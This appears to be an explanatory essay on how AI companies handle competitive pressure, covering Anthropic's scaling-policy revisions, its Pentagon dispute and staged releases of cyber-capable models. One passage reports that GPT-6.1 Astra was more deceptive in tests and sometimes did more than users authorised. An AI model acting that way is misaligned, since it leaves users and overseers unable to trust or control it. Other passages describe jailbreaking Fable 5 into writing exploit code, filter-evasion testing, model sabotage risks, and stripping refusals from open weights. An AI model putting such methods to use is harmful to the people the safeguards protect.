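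With a payoff of 3, a company that knows its rival is pausing would rather pause too. Companies race only because they doubt each other, so trust would solve the problem, and inspectors who could verify a pause would help build it. With a payoff of 5, a company gains by racing even when it is certain its rival has paused, so inspectors aren't enough and someone has to punish racing. A penalty above 2 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, pausing is better only if the rival is likely enough to pause, so the companies still need to trust each other. At 1.5, for example, the rival must be more than 50% likely to pause.

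If racing alone is worth 3 and pausing together is worth 4, a believable unilateral promise to pause works well, since the rival does better by pausing too. If racing alone is worth 5, the rival will race and leave the company that promised with nothing. A promise to pause only if the rival does avoids that outcome, and the rival must then choose between 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. But once the rival has paused, the company that made the promise could get 5 by racing alone, so someone still has to enforce the promise.

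The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will pause. If it has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just under two thirds. If one rival that keeps racing is enough to spoil the pause, the company should race even though it thinks each rival will very probably pause.

Nobody knows whether an AI company would do better by keeping to a joint pause or by breaking it while its rivals kept to it. Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined, which fits the first case, but people can sincerely prefer a joint pause to a joint race and still be tempted to break the pause.

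### The pause promise of 2023

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the American system for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In the first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2 at level 2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it could meet those requirements, it would pause training, delay release, or both.

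Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, and so couldn't become dangerous between one test and the next. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff examined the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

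The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, with the stated aim of avoiding a race to the bottom. Anthropic therefore could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one from OpenAI.

The policy made only one exception for competitors. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help stop it. The board could also amend the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and this ordinary power turned out to matter much more.

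In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reserving the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous the overall situation was and press the US government to regulate. This reversed the 2023 footnote and made the promise to pause partly conditional sixteen months before version 3. But the main text of version 2.2, from May 2025, still committed Anthropic to restricting both deployment and further training if it could not put the level 3 safeguards in place.

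Anthropic changed some requirements shortly before they would have applied. It dropped its promise to define each level in advance on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. On 14 May, eight days before that release, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. That may be right, but a promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it a week before it becomes hard to keep.

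The policy did have some effect, though Anthropic hadn't yet needed to pause. The company built better filters for weapons-related questions because it needed them to release its next models, and it has credited the policy with forcing that work.

### What version 3 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do.

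| Danger | What Anthropic thinks every developer should show | What Anthropic plans for itself |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Neither use nor theft of the model makes individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep at least its level 3 protections; expects to meet the industry standard |
| Expert-backed teams make new weapons potentially far worse than Covid-19 | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security | Apply those protections to more uses and propose policies to governments |
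| Models with extensive access sabotage the people relying on them | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring; expects to meet the industry standard |
| Models automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Even top-tier states and company insiders can't use the models for catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and public reports; no guarantee of safety |

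The columns differ most on new weapons and automated research, where a developer might have to keep out a powerful government's spies. Anthropic had relied on safeguards it adopted regardless of what rivals did for the lesser dangers, but it stopped promising such safeguards for the worst ones.

Anthropic sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, rather than hard requirements, and grades its progress. It has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. This was a demanding goal, because the system had to match or beat everything that outsiders in the company's paid bug-hunting programme had found. An earlier goal, to launch some ambitious security projects, was much easier because it didn't require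 the projects to achieve anything.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act. In that case, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide.

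The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model's opinion is weak evidence about whether similar models are safe, so outside reviewers matter more.

Anthropic must arrange outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions serious enough that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they get a nearly complete version of the report. But they receive it within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may already have gone ahead by the time they object.

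In practice, Anthropic has done more than this minimum. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that METR had reviewed several Risk Reports over the previous year, and that the consulting firm Accenture is now an evaluator too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

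Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The revisions let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stopped promising completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says this change protects highly sensitive information as the company grows. That is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important.

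### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

The pause promise survives in a much smaller form in an appendix on competitors. It has three parts, each with its own condition.

| Condition | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead |
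| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that its risks are contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it catches up |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

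Anthropic has to pause if it is safely ahead or if everyone else is careful. It has no such duty in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely. The appendix is a promise to cooperate with cooperators, much like the successful strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated races. But that strategy also started with a safe move, before a player knew what its opponent would do, while Anthropic first requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

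That evidence will be hard to get. Anthropic admits it will often not know whether a condition applies. Developers keep their best models and much of their security secret, and a company has little reason to look hard for evidence that would require it to stop. If two companies adopted the same appendix, each could reasonably keep racing while waiting for proof that the other was safe. Embedded evaluators could help by giving each company a credible account of its rivals' safeguards. A shared deadline would also help, because neither company would have to move first.

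In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It had always been free to pause, and it called the change a clarification. It has since used that freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay shows that Anthropic can restrain itself without a rule, but rivals can't rely on it to do so again when no rule requires it.

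The conditions also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of growth into one, so if the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

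The doubling is relative to the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic counts only the overall pace, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount. The company argues that the threshold should detect runaway improvement. The drawback is that models could be doing most of the research before the appendix applied.

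METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, which is close to a doubling, and the margin of error includes a doubling. Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, as Ajeya Cotra of METR believes, the appendix would probably not have required it to pause. Several competitors were close behind, so Anthropic was not clearly in the lead. The break-ins at all four companies and the weak grades in the AI Safety Index make it hard to argue that every competitor had contained its risks.

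### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a careful developer that paused alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. By the time a long laboratory trial was over, more powerful models were available.

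The US government had also become less interested in regulation, and the highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

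The argument about impossible safeguards doesn't support dropping the 2023 promise. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet its requirements, so finding that it couldn't meet them was a reason to expect a pause rather than to think the promise had been a mistake. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping the promise, and Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023, when it wrote a footnote to stop itself from using them as an excuse.

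Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong the day the new policy appeared. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that it was making commitments it couldn't later undo. But he argued that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments.

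His point about distortion is a good one. A company that faces ruin if a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic's difficulties with Opus 4.6 show how much room for judgement the tests left. An honest report of high risk is more useful to everyone else than a strained finding of low risk.

His point about revision is less convincing. It fits the October 2024 footnote, but the 2023 exception covered rogue states in an emergency, not ordinary commercial rivals. Anthropic also advertised the promise as firm. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described the policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable part. In 2023, Evan Hubinger published an essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". People who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public because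 of such statements have a fair complaint.

Williams and Freund warn that the retreat may also spread to other companies. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He was glad of the Risk Reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

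On the evidence, Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, although it followed the policy's own procedure for amendments and no one has shown that it trained a model the old rules forbade. The new policy may still be better than a rule the company would have bent when it applied. But Anthropic can't easily make another unilateral commitment that its rivals will believe. That matters because, in the two-company game, a credible promise to pause would have been enough to stop the other company if racing alone has a payoff of 3. Anthropic never tested its assumption that its rivals would have kept racing.

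### The clauses in rivals' frameworks

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend on what competitors did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

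Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among those who responded. One worry is that a company only has to be slightly more protective than the worst developer. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a reckless rival's rated 40, OpenAI could in principle drop to 41 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

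OpenAI starts from strict requirements that it may loosen if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from its own discretion and tightens its requirements if its rivals are careful or far behind. In a close race with one reckless company, the two policies lead to similar results. OpenAI can lower its safeguards after publicly acknowledging the change, and Anthropic can go ahead after publishing a comparison with its competitors and getting approval from its board and trustees. Anthropic's procedure is more demanding as written, but OpenAI's has the advantage of requiring the company to announce a change from a standard it set in advance.

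Google DeepMind was more open about its dependence on others. Its framework of February 2025 recommended its security measures to the whole field, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Whether Google DeepMind adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others did. Anthropic's version 3 relied on similar reasoning a year later. Google DeepMind's framework caused much less controversy, probably because the company had never promised to pause alone.

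Meta's framework of the same month also made its safety commitment depend on competitors, through its definition of danger rather than a separate clause. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that helped attackers just as much, Meta's model would no longer meet that definition. One careless release by a rival could therefore weaken Meta's standard automatically, without the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had promised.

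By early 2025, Anthropic's three main rivals had all made their safeguards depend in some way on what the rest of the industry did. Version 3 brought Anthropic closer to them. This is the reverse of the race to the top, in which the rivals would have moved toward Anthropic's unilateral promise.

### A separate document for the law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and made large developers' published safety frameworks binding. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

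Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect. It could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, but then any departure from that policy might have violated the law. The company says the two documents serve different purposes. The Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on the most extreme threats, such as human extinction or the destabilisation of whole societies, and doesn't use California's definitions.

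Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. This is a serious complaint because the dangers of automated research arise inside the company, before customers see a model. In the list Zvi reproduces, Calvin also blames Anthropic for being the first company to make such a split, which others could then copy.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law, while its *Preparedness Framework* still describes practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI notes that the documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently.

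There is a decent case for separating binding commitments from ambitious goals. If every goal were legally binding, cautious lawyers would remove most of the ambition, and researchers would have to ask permission to try a new safeguard. But the separation also means that California enforces only the binding commitments, and each company remains free to abandon the rest. SB 53 makes the two-company game safer only to the extent that the binding document includes commitments a company would otherwise be tempted to drop.

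### The refusal to the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped the pause promise, it kept a different unilateral commitment, its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

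Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3 took effect, and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he didn't oppose such weapons in principle.

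The department replied that it had no plans for either use, that existing law already restricted surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military could carry out. The last point is serious, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. It justifies buying from another company, but it is much harder to see how it justifies punishing Anthropic.

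On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The formal notice in March was narrower and concerned the use of Claude in military contracts. Anthropic sued. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

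OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman had just told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and he said the new contract included them. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and policy. For example, it barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control, so a change of policy might remove the restriction. OpenAI argued that it had better protection in practice because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved.

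Many users and some of OpenAI's employees were unconvinced. Altman soon admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei had called OpenAI's approach mostly safety theatre in a memo to staff. He apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked.

The other contractors gave Anthropic less support. xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified work before the deadline. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement included language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto what the military did.

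Rivals defended Anthropic's right to refuse but made the refusal much less effective. Altman publicly opposed the supply-chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the terms OpenAI had received. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their employers to insist on the same limits as Anthropic. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in court, and so did Microsoft. But the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier for a given job, and it soon had several. If all four contractors had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models, or try to compel the companies.

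The dispute resembles the game in which acting alone is worth 5, because a company that expects its rivals to refuse can gain a valuable customer by agreeing. But Anthropic, which refused alone, did better than the 0 in the table. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend, and nine months later investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Public attention had changed the payoffs, as Amodei's account of the race to the top would predict. However, few customers are likely to follow a dispute about model security as closely as one about autonomous weapons.

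Anthropic's refusal also had some influence on OpenAI's contract. OpenAI probably would not have added the surveillance ban within days of signing if Anthropic had not just lost its own contract over the same issue. The ban was a clearer limit than OpenAI had first accepted, though the government still got advanced AI for classified work.

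## Closed developers that delay or limit release

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had kept Claude's weights private. If it had published the weights, the military could have run Claude on its own computers for any purpose. Keeping weights private also lets a developer delay a model's release, or offer the model only to selected users, until its safeguards are ready.

### What private weights allow

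Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can check who they are, refuse some and give trusted ones more access. Anthropic has one vetting programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that members can apply to use cybersecurity and biology capabilities that the company blocks or limits for the public.

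The developer can also monitor use. One question about a software flaw is probably innocent, but hundreds from the same account may be preparation for an attack, and the developer needs records to notice the pattern. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began to require customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it admitted would lose it some goodwill. It has since made an exception for some security customers who already had a no-storage arrangement. They can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that runs the monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure. This is an odd exception because those customers, though vetted, have the fewest filters between them and the model's hacking abilities.

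If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can replace the safeguard for every user at once or switch the model off.

### What private weights do not prevent

A thief who copies the weights gets a model without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall it. Private weights are therefore only as safe as the company's security, and RAND doubts that any company can currently stop the most capable states from stealing them.

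Rivals can also imitate a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The imitator still needs computing power and a fairly strong model to start from, and it learns only from the questions it asked. But it skips much of the expensive work of finding good answers to hard problems, and its copy lacks the original's filters.

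In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to find the connections between accounts. Requests to Fable 5 that look like distillation go to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Limiting a model to a few dozen known organisations makes distillation much harder, but that protection mostly ends once the developer sells the model to everyone.

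Delaying release also does not prevent harm during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, then-unreleased model, according to MacRumors (2026). A delay can increase this danger because staff can use the model for longer before outsiders examine it. OpenAI now treats internal use more like a release. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that can block a model's internal use. The company also monitors the full chains of reasoning of models used internally and encrypts the copies it saves during training.

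### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first tried a staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. It feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

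Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while stopping other scientists from checking its work. In August two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full GPT-2 model and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI's caution had delayed the public release of such a model by about six months. Its fears about GPT-2 itself look exaggerated, though it had described the decision partly as practice for more dangerous models.

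Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022. Several of its founders, including Amodei and former OpenAI policy director Jack Clark, had already helped develop the practice of restricted release while at OpenAI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix important software first.

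Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's skill at security to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software; the company had not built the model as a hacking tool. The danger is hard to remove in training because a model that can repair a flaw usually understands how to exploit it.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*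 (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

The best outside estimate of Mythos Preview's advance comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to crash or take control of a program. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

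The advance in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, which would have turned up more flaws even with older models. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Mythos had clearer advantages in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

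Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it describes Mythos as a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos was the first model to complete one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Quinn reports that the institute still couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

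These results justify some caution about releasing the model. Many organisations take weeks to install a patch after it is published, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. A model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks makes those weeks much more dangerous, even if it finds few flaws that older models would have missed.

### The public version and the government's order

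On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that passed risky questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 then because it felt more confident in those guardrails.

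The filters are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past a filter would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It said it knew of no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities, but expected that someone would eventually find one.

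On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

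The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

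On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

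If Anthropic's account of the tests is right, the order was disproportionate, because Fable 5 had revealed nothing that older models didn't. The government's testers reportedly agreed that the safeguards were very strong. A short suspension while somebody checked Amazon's report would be easier to defend if the letter had specified what Anthropic should check.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure.

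The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic more than five weeks before the company announced Mythos, and over a different matter. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* incorrectly describes the blacklisting as the climax of the dispute over Mythos.

### Delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August. It told Axios that, after its own tests, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it announced further pauses. The model came out on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

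Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive in tests than the previous model, and it sometimes did more than users had authorised without checking with them. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but gave it up on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

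Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and offered it first to security specialists in its Fairwind Program, along with a small group of other testers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four things Google wanted to strengthen first:

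- defences against misuse
- resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour
- the isolated environments in which the model works

| Model | Stated reason | Time held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Could find and exploit software flaws | Nine weeks from its announcement | A filtered model of the same class for everyone; a fuller version for vetted users |
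| GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" hacking ability not ruled out | About four weeks | General release with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Possible misuse for hacking; unfinished safeguards | Two weeks | Release to developers and paying subscribers; an unfiltered version for vetted defenders |

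In August, OpenAI was probably responding to its own test results rather than copying Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days before the second announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

GPT-6.1 is a less clear case because Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development earlier in September, which made a cancellation less embarrassing. Still, Jain's reasons were specific to the model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, which was an awkward time to cancel a launch. The Mythos restriction was also a poor precedent for this decision, because Anthropic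 had worried mainly about people misusing Mythos, while OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6.1 would harm its users.

Google's release looks most like Anthropic's. Both companies gave vetted defenders a version without the usual cyber filters and sold a filtered version to others, and Google had seen Anthropic's method as a Glasswing partner. But OpenAI had opened a programme for vetted security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Glasswing. The US government was also encouraging the practice. It had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and Google was taking part in a voluntary government process for testing models before release. Anthropic's example may have shaped Google's plan, but Google had other reasons to adopt it and might well have done much the same anyway.

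Google was also in a hurry. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes months of delays, a cancelled model and the departure of several Gemini leaders. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* adds that Google had always planned to start the wider rollout with paying customers. Giving a small group access two weeks early is close to an ordinary staged launch. Google published a 217-page safety report that October. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several of the company's own danger thresholds. He calls the report's length "The Way" but found that it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them.

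### How long a restriction protects

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough forecast of how long Anthropic's lead in hacking ability would last. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead, it would match Mythos about four months after April, in early August. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra came out four weeks later and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The forecast is less precise than this match suggests, because at the extremes of Epoch AI's two intervals the lead could have been anything from nothing to a year.

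GPT-6 Astra also had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers the same abilities. The protection ends when attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Z.ai usually publishes its models' weights, and anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. That puts the head start at about six months from the start of Glasswing, the same as GPT-2's in 2019.

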